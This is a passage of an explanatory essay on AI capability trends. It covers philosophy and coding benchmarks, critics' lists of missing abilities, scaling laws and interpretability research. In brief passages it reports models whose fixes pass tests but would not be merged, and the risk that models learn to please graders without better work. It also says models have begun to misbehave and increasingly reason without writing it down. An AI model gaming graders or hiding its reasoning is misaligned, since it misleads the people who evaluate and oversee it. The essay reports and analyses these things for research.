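Philosophy ought to be close to the worst case for AI, because experts still dispute the answers. Cooper and colleagues, of Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, therefore score models on how well they judge arguments. Their main benchmark, LMCA, has 560 short texts that each defend a position in philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated the arguments for qualities such as strength and correctness, and models rate the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, the best achievable score is probably about 85.

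LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's opinions are consistent (for instance, the model should never rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone). The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory, which do have right answers. If the ceiling is 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

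The results support the claim that AI is worse at work that is hard to check. Models have nearly mastered the multiple-choice questions, with Claude Fable 5 getting 98% right, but they are still well short of the ceiling at judging arguments, including some about the same subject. The index has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027. Todd extrapolates from the trend that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

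Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model could raise its score partly by learning one philosopher's taste. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the team reports that people agreed with each other much more than models agreed with people. Judging an objection is also easier than developing a new theory, and the index doesn't yet score arguments that models write.

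### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can judge the same work both automatically and by hand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems that OpenAI later abandoned. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who wrote them. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

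METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, and a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On this scale, maintainers' approval was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

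This is strong evidence that the automatic score exaggerated how useful the models were. The evidence that approval rose more slowly than the automatic score is much weaker. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects approval rose faster than the automatic score.

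Comparing gains in percentage points per year is also misleading. Suppose the share of fixes that pass the tests rises from 40% to 80%, and maintainers always approve half of those that pass. Approval then rises from 20% to 40%. Both rates double, but approval gains half as many points. The slower trend METR found could therefore appear even if maintainers rejected the same share of passing fixes throughout.

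The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes suggest that quality was improving too. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's fixes about as often as its predecessor's, but they rejected many more of them only because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, rather than because it didn't work. The next Claude model in the study improved mostly in code quality.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the automatic tests. In a small sample covering 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit focused on problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in most of them. If the tests wrongly rejected more fixes than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller than 24 points. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better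 instructions would remove many of the faults in the agents' fixes.

Code changes that a maintainer approves can still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 AI-written changes that popular open-source projects had accepted with 5,044 human changes to the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes. Agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work, so the difference may not be due to skill alone.

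### Does skill carry over?

If training on mathematics and code makes models better at everything, the lack of an automatic check for open-ended work matters less. Todd thinks skills do carry over in this way. Code quality improved even though the tests ignored style, which gives his view some support, but developers may also have trained their models on human preferences about code.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides some evidence that improvements on other benchmarks only partly carry over to philosophical argument. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but scored below Claude Opus 5 on the index. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the leading models from two other companies, also scored below other models from their own companies.

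Developers might not need carry-over if they can train on the open-ended task itself. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* investigates whether the expert ratings in LMCA can be used to improve models as well as test them. If they can, judging arguments will become more like a verifiable task.

Evidence about open-ended work, like that about general ability, has to come from tasks that someone can score, which are probably easier to train on. Todd cites a benchmark that measures research taste by how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result. This measures how efficiently the model designs experiments, but not whether the result was worth pursuing.

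Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares the usual way of testing AI to searching under a streetlight. It proposes regularly trying AI on tasks from people's jobs and accepting less precise, more subjective results. Such trials are increasingly needed even in technical fields. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

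How far we can trust subjective grades depends on the kind of mistakes graders make. Graders often disagree, and METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the fixes that real projects had accepted. But if graders are equally inconsistent every year, that makes a trend harder to see without creating a false one. A steady bias is a bigger problem, because models could get better at pleasing graders without doing better work. Reader polls are the most vulnerable to this, and the Remote Labor Index is less vulnerable because each result can be compared with a professional's work.

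### Slow ability or slow adoption?

AI can have small effects on the economy because it is improving slowly at the work that matters, or because people and organisations are slow to use it. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise slow adoption, and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster way to test new drugs.

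Narayanan sees a precedent in software. He says AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between defined tasks, which is essential but too hard to specify to hand over to AI. All of this could be true even if AI were improving equally fast at every kind of task, so slow economic change is weak evidence that AI is improving more slowly on work that is hard to check.

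Adoption can also run ahead of measured ability. Todd reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, although the model he cites could complete only a sixth of Harvey's legal tasks that year. In mathematics, ability is ahead of practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, although he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

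Experiments that compare people working with and without AI could separate the two explanations, but they are getting harder to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and it started a second study that August with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the new data in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. These programmers probably gained the most from AI, so the study is likely to underestimate how much it helps.

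## Which abilities do critics say are still missing?

Some critics say that current methods cannot produce certain abilities at all, so rising scores, even on good tests, bring general intelligence no closer. This goes further than saying that AI improves slowly at open-ended work. These critics usually name the abilities, so we can compare their older lists with what machines later did.

### The first-step fallacy

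The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic version of this argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He saw striking early successes followed by a stall in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In 1957, for example, a program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on logic, and Herbert Simon, one of its makers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 his team's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice.

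Dreyfus blamed the assumption that thinking is a continuum, on which any success counts as progress towards human intelligence. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He also compared them to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. He later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), noting that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 in turn as steps towards general AI.

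The argument shows that an impressive success may not be a step towards the goal, but it doesn't rule out that a particular success is one. A rocket that climbs 100 kilometres is still far from the moon, but a bigger rocket of the same kind could get there, while a taller tree could not. So we should ask what happens when people push the same method further. Extending Deep Blue's method would only have produced better chess. A method that leads towards the goal should keep producing abilities that nobody designed it for and get past obstacles that critics named in advance.

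Comparing LLMs to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, is misleading because models that began as text predictors now write programs, prove theorems and work out some unfamiliar games. But their progress could still reach a limit, even if it has been steady so far. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that can predict whether scaling up current methods will be enough to produce general intelligence.

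### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined sensing and movement for a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Mitchell concludes that people misjudge difficulty because they are unaware of most of what their own minds do. If she is right, a machine's success at something people find hard is weak evidence that it is close to general intelligence.

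Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox and suspects it reflects which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. In the remaining 200 tasks, everything hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

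In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes the milder claim that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't match people at outlining objects in photographs until the 2010s. If the correlation is that weak, we can't predict much about what machines will do next from their success or failure on tasks people find hard.

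Computer vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing it after the breakthrough of about 2012, and that researchers had most of the ideas behind that breakthrough before Moravec published his book but lacked fast enough chips. An ability can therefore seem to need a new theory when it needs better hardware.

### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that AI models lack some abilities because the data needed to learn them are missing. Models learn mostly from what people write and do, and some of the mental processes behind that behaviour leave few traces. A published proof, for instance, rarely records the dead ends or why the author abandoned them. The paper uses "cognitive dark matter" to mean brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone.

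Critics name six missing abilities. Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking, and cognitive flexibility is changing strategy when the old one stops working. Abductive reasoning is forming a possible explanation, which may be new, from observations. The others are lifelong learning, emotional intelligence, and social and common-sense reasoning.

To illustrate, they asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising three simple chess endings, and gave each model ten attempts. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code but often set up illegal positions. In interactive sessions, Claude Code kept failing in the same way after feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would probably have made sure the puzzles worked.

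They also argue that developers don't notice such gaps because they rarely test for them. Of the 37 benchmarks that three companies reported when launching new models, only two clearly tested the neglected abilities. One was ARC-AGI-2 and the other simulated customer service. As a remedy, they want to record people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity during complex tasks, starting with about 500 hours of data, and train models on the recordings.

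The diagnosis is plausible, but there is little evidence that ordinary training can't supply these abilities. In August 2026, Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC tests to show that models struggle with unfamiliar rules. A month later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the newest of those tests, presumably without being trained on brain recordings. Reinforcement learning may make up for the missing data, because a model rewarded for correct results can learn to check its work even if its training text rarely showed people doing so.

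### Continual learning

An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out for a user in one session is gone in the next unless software saves a record. Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience without losing earlier skills. That loss is hard to avoid because a neural network uses the same parameters for many skills, and adjusting them to fit new material can damage old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

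Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that LLMs cannot learn on the job and that general intelligence will need a different design. Khoja and Hiscott call the usual workaround a "capability contortion", in which a model keeps a very long record in its working memory to make up for having no long-term memory. They think this is impractical over weeks or months.

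By late 2026, keeping a record of each game was enough for Astra to score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but this didn't give it a lasting skill. Someone who plays a hundred such games should be better at the next one, while Astra starts each game with the same parameters. Developers retrain their models and release new versions every few months, so the product improves with experience, but slowly and in the same way for everyone. A firm can also give a model written instructions, but much of what an experienced employee knows isn't written down.

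### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. Mineault and colleagues note that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours. The robotaxi company Waymo started testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The comparison overstates the teenagers' sample efficiency, because they have already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

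Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a related complaint about generalisation, or how far a learner can apply what it has learned. Mitchell quotes him in her 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, as saying in autumn 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He called this "a very fundamental thing". He does credit LLMs with some understanding, having argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations.

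Almost a year after Sutskever's remark, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person, which is hard to reconcile with a broad claim that models can't learn quickly from little experience. The critics may still be right by Chollet's definition, which also counts what a model absorbed in training. Needing so much training matters most where data is scarce, as with a very rare disease or the layout of one person's kitchen.

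### Learning from video and the physical world

Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell quotes them with some sympathy in The Yale Review and adds that people are curious, have bodies and care about what happens to them.

The robotics chapter of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) gives a more specific reason why bodies might matter. A system that acts can find out what causes what, whereas one that only watches or reads learns which things tend to occur together. For instance, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but anyone who pushes the needle down by hand will find that this doesn't bring rain. According to the chapter, a body is enough to make such learning possible but is not strictly necessary, and there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level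 robots.

LeCun and Browning's sentence no longer describes the leading models. Developers now also train them on images and sound, and let them act on computers and see the results. LeCun also argues more broadly that predicting text is much easier than predicting the world. To predict the next word, a model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It can't do the same for every possible image, because even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰. Most differences between real video frames, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, also don't matter. LeCun therefore favors systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel.

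The test scores that Khoja and Hiscott collected in 2025 partly support him. On IntPhys 2, a benchmark in which models judge whether the events in videos are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. But spatial reasoning was improving quickly. On part of SPACE, a test of that ability, the score rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for people.

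Self-driving cars show that machines can learn to handle at least one messy physical setting, and Narayanan says they are already much safer than human drivers. But in January 2026 he still listed playing soccer among tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The year's best-known results, in mathematics, software and games on a grid, didn't require a body.

### Planning and reliability

Hierarchical planning means dividing a goal into smaller goals, and those into steps, and revising the plan when something fails. For example, to move house you have to hire a van, which means finding your driving licence. LeCun has long listed hierarchical planning among the abilities that LLMs lack. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel found in early 2025 that AI systems struggled with long-term planning.

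That has changed, at least for work on computers. METR measures how long people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. A model couldn't do two days' work without some ability to plan, although these tasks don't require planning down to the level of hand movements.

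However, a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. People can do better than this formula predicts because they notice and correct their mistakes.

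Mineault and colleagues used METR's data to test whether models have learned to recover from mistakes as people do. If a system's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, and it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on half of tasks that are 3.1 times as long. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. For leading models from GPT-4 onwards, the ratio is about 5, and for people it is about 25. The models' ratio hardly changed between GPT-4 and Mythos, so the researchers conclude that later models make fewer mistakes per step but are no better at recovering from them. They warn that trustworthy work on very long tasks may remain out of reach.

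Their figures for people make the warning less worrying. METR's human testers completed half of the tasks that took about 90 minutes. On 16-hour tasks they completed only about 20%, while Mythos completed half. People's success declines more gradually as tasks get longer, but it starts declining much sooner. If both fitted curves held for longer tasks, people would overtake Mythos only beyond 200 hours, where both would fail about 98% of the time. The gradual decline might also come from differences in ability among the testers rather than from people recovering from mistakes. When weaker testers fail even on short tasks and the strongest succeed on long ones, the group's curve is flatter even if nobody corrects an error.

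Mitchell is more concerned with the kind of mistakes models make. In The Yale Review she describes an Apple study that added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. In 2025 all the models the Apple researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. An employer can more easily plan around a worker who is weak at arithmetic than around one who can solve advanced problems but may be misled by an irrelevant detail.

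### Forming new concepts

Scientists sometimes explain an observation by introducing an idea that nobody had before. Mineault and colleagues think models have few chances to learn to do this from data because such insights are rare. Chollet's foundation calls the same weakness the "invention gap".

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for it. As The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, mathematicians had described curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. The system would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

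A success would be strong evidence of invention, provided that no later physics had slipped into the training data and the question contained no hint of the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers train models on today, so the system might fail for lack of data. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory. The test therefore suits Hassabis's demanding idea of AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, much better than Legg's minimal AGI.

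The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that models can already combine known ideas in ways that surprise experts. It is still unclear whether models can also invent concepts that other people find useful. Finding out may take years, because researchers have to try a new concept before they know whether it is useful.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey that accompanied the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey as a whole had 475 respondents, of whom about two-thirds were academics and 19% worked for companies.

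Fewer people probably answered this question, because respondents chose which topics to comment on. Only 31% answered the questions about robots, and 36% answered those in another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions about AGI drew a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 170 people. That is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large majority, but the people who chose the topic may not be typical of the field.

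The question asked only about scaling up current approaches, and it covered all of them, though people often quote the result as a judgment on LLMs. Someone who expected AGI within five years from larger models plus one new method for continual learning could therefore have answered "very unlikely". The panel finished in spring 2025, so the respondents hadn't seen any of the results from 2026.

### How earlier lists have fared

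| Ability | Who called it hard or out of reach | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating ordinary language | Dreyfus, 1965 | Achieved |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Dreyfus, 1965 | Achieved |
| Expert chess and Go | Dreyfus, 1965 | Achieved |
| A one-year-old's perception and mobility | Moravec, 1988 | Partly achieved |
| Carrying on a conversation | Mitchell, 2021 | Achieved |
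| Driving | Mitchell, 2021 | Achieved in some places |
| Housework | Mitchell, 2021 | Not in general use |
| Long-term planning | AAAI panel, 2025 | Partly achieved, on computers |
| Continual learning | AAAI panel, 2025 | Mostly missing |

Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten-year predictions would fail, and his diagnosis was better than the table suggests. He was criticising programs that followed hand-written rules, and those programs never translated well. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. But he was wrong to think that such a machine couldn't be a digital computer, since neural networks run on digital chips.

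Some of Dreyfus's other objections have held up less well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s, engineers built robots that could play it.

The lists also change as machines improve. In 2021 Mitchell counted Go and translation, which Dreyfus had thought largely or wholly out of reach, among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. She put conversation among the hardest. ChatGPT came out the following year, and in an essay in The Yale Review she grants that AI can now converse on seemingly any topic but denies that it understands language as people do. Her position is consistent, but it replaces a claim about what machines can do, which anyone can check, with one about how they do it.

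This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that machines will never do something, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining abilities will arrive soon. Critics drop abilities from the list once machines acquire them, so the ones left are those that have gone unsolved the longest. Household robotics and continual learning remain unsolved after several generations of methods.

### Does the rest need only ordinary engineering?

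Khoja and Hiscott expect steady improvement with known methods to close every gap on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard except continual learning. They expect continual learning to need a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, rather than a paradigm shift like the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs.

There is good evidence about why models fall short in several abilities. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggests that developers already knew ways to reduce the problem. A small start-up had better voice models than the largest AI companies, so the large companies may have been neglecting sound rather than struggling with it. On a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles came as text, which suggests that they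 could reason well enough but couldn't process the images properly.

Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. Models scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, so there was no upward trend to extend, and the two relied on the hope that general progress would raise that score too. They are also guessing about continual learning, because nobody can measure the size of a breakthrough before someone makes it. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested in August 2025 that a model might update its parameters during a conversation. That would be close to existing techniques but would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since the late 1980s.

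Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 on the scorecard by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90, so his forecast depends on solving continual learning.

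## Does AI progress depend on understanding intelligence?

So far, AI has advanced without a theory of intelligence, or even a full theory of the networks it uses. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds this unusual, because in most sciences reliable technology grew out of theory. Researchers could trace every step of the rule-based programs that Dreyfus criticised, but those programs failed outside limited settings. The statistical methods that followed had mathematical guarantees, but making the models bigger did not reliably improve them. Deep learning has produced better results than either approach, although its theory is the weakest of the three.

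Nguyen's explanation is that testing has replaced understanding. An AI developer can try a change and keep it if the score rises, without knowing why it helped, whereas an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it.

### Why large networks generalise

Traditional statistics can explain why a small model works on new examples. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so if it passes close to a thousand points, the points probably follow a real pattern. A curve with a thousand adjustable numbers could pass through any thousand points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next one.

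A standard formula makes this precise. If training picks one model out of H possible models using n examples, then with 95% probability its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most

√((ln H + 3) / 2n)

A model with 100 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰ possible versions. With 50,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to 15 percentage points. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, the limit is about 1,900 percentage points, which is useless because error rates can't exceed 100%.

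The formula gives only an upper limit, so large networks might still have been unable to memorise. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) ruled this out in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned all 50,000 random labels. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network classified 86% of new photographs correctly, or 89% with standard techniques that discourage memorising.

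Limited capacity therefore can't explain why networks generalise, because this one had room to memorise everything and still learned the real pattern when there was one. The techniques against memorising aren't the main reason either, since they added only three points. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, and a good explanation has to account for why training on real data usually finds one that also works on new data.

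Researchers have a partial answer. For simple models, they can prove that the usual training method settles on the boundary that leaves the widest margin between categories. A wide margin helps because a slightly different example is less likely to fall on the wrong side. *Position* describes how this proof led to a prediction that the margin in real networks should keep growing even after they classify every training example correctly. Experiments on images of digits and objects confirmed the prediction.

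Diffusion models are the networks behind many image generators. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that these models start to produce good new images after the same amount of training, however many examples they have. They start to copy their training images only later, after an amount of training that grows in proportion to the number of examples. Developers with large datasets therefore have a long period in which they can stop training safely. Bonnaire and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically for a simplified network and observed it in standard ones.

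These results concern new examples of the same kind as the training data. General intelligence also requires handling new kinds of task, where theory is much less useful. Nguyen notes that there is not even a reliable way to predict which inputs are too different from the training data for a network to handle.

### Scaling laws

The most useful quantitative predictions in deep learning come from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to measurements. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and obtained

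L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of text.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, so the shortage of text added five times as much to the loss as the shortage of parameters. The team then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, using about as much computing power. Its predicted loss was only 0.05 lower, at 1.94, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

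Scaling laws can be used without an explanation of why they hold, just as sailors used tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. The constants in scaling laws come from measurement and are not settled. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from the original Chinchilla paper and obtained a different value for the first term, 1.82.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation for the parameter term. An LLM represents each concept as a direction in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so the directions have to overlap, which causes errors. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling m, the model's width, halves the interference. If a model's depth grows in step with its width, its parameter count N grows as the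 cube of the width, and this part of the loss should shrink as N^(−1/3). The measured exponent of 0.34 is very close to 1/3. The theory doesn't explain the text term, however, and a lower loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do.

### Why abilities appear when they do

Some abilities seem absent in small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide steady improvement. For example, as a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. But the scoring method doesn't explain why accuracy on each digit reaches 90% at one model size rather than another.

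In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) completely explained one such jump in a tiny network that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network first memorised the sums it had seen, and much later its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The researchers examined its parameters and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by trigonometry. This mechanism had been forming gradually since well before the jump. Nobody has explained any ability of a leading LLM this completely.

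### What happens inside a trained model

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* introduces LLMs by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Developers can read every parameter, but they can't explain what billions of them do together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to find out by reverse-engineering the networks, and their progress is probably the best current measure of how well people understand these systems.

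The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that receives many numbers and outputs one. Most researchers had stopped studying single neurons because these seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In InceptionV1, an early image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which here means that a network with too few neurons uses the same one for unrelated concepts. In 2023, OpenAI researchers judged only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

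Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread the evidence. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Other neurons expand from one meaning to a neighbouring one during training. One that detected the letters "iy", for example, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He offers the figure as a rough guide, and it depends on how strictly one defines "one job".

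*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron made the word "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

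A model may be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons hardly matter at any one moment. In one test, keeping only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons that 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. At one neuron a second, reading those 286,000 would take more than three days for a single token.

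Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, estimated in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure is compatible with 90% of neurons having one main job, because most of what a model does depends on how its neurons combine, which a list of each neuron's job doesn't explain. The new findings make understanding models look more feasible, since researchers may be able to study the network's own parts instead of first training a second network to untangle them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is uncertain whether the methods work on companies' closed models.

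Two of the largest interpretability teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with a more direct use (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team followed a year later, and now favors work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The teams changed direction partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partly because other work had become urgent. Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigation now, and newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

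One of the more promising tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put the activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other methods. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. They can show what a model is representing at a given moment without explaining how it got there, so they are more useful for monitoring than as theory.

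### Alchemy and steam engines

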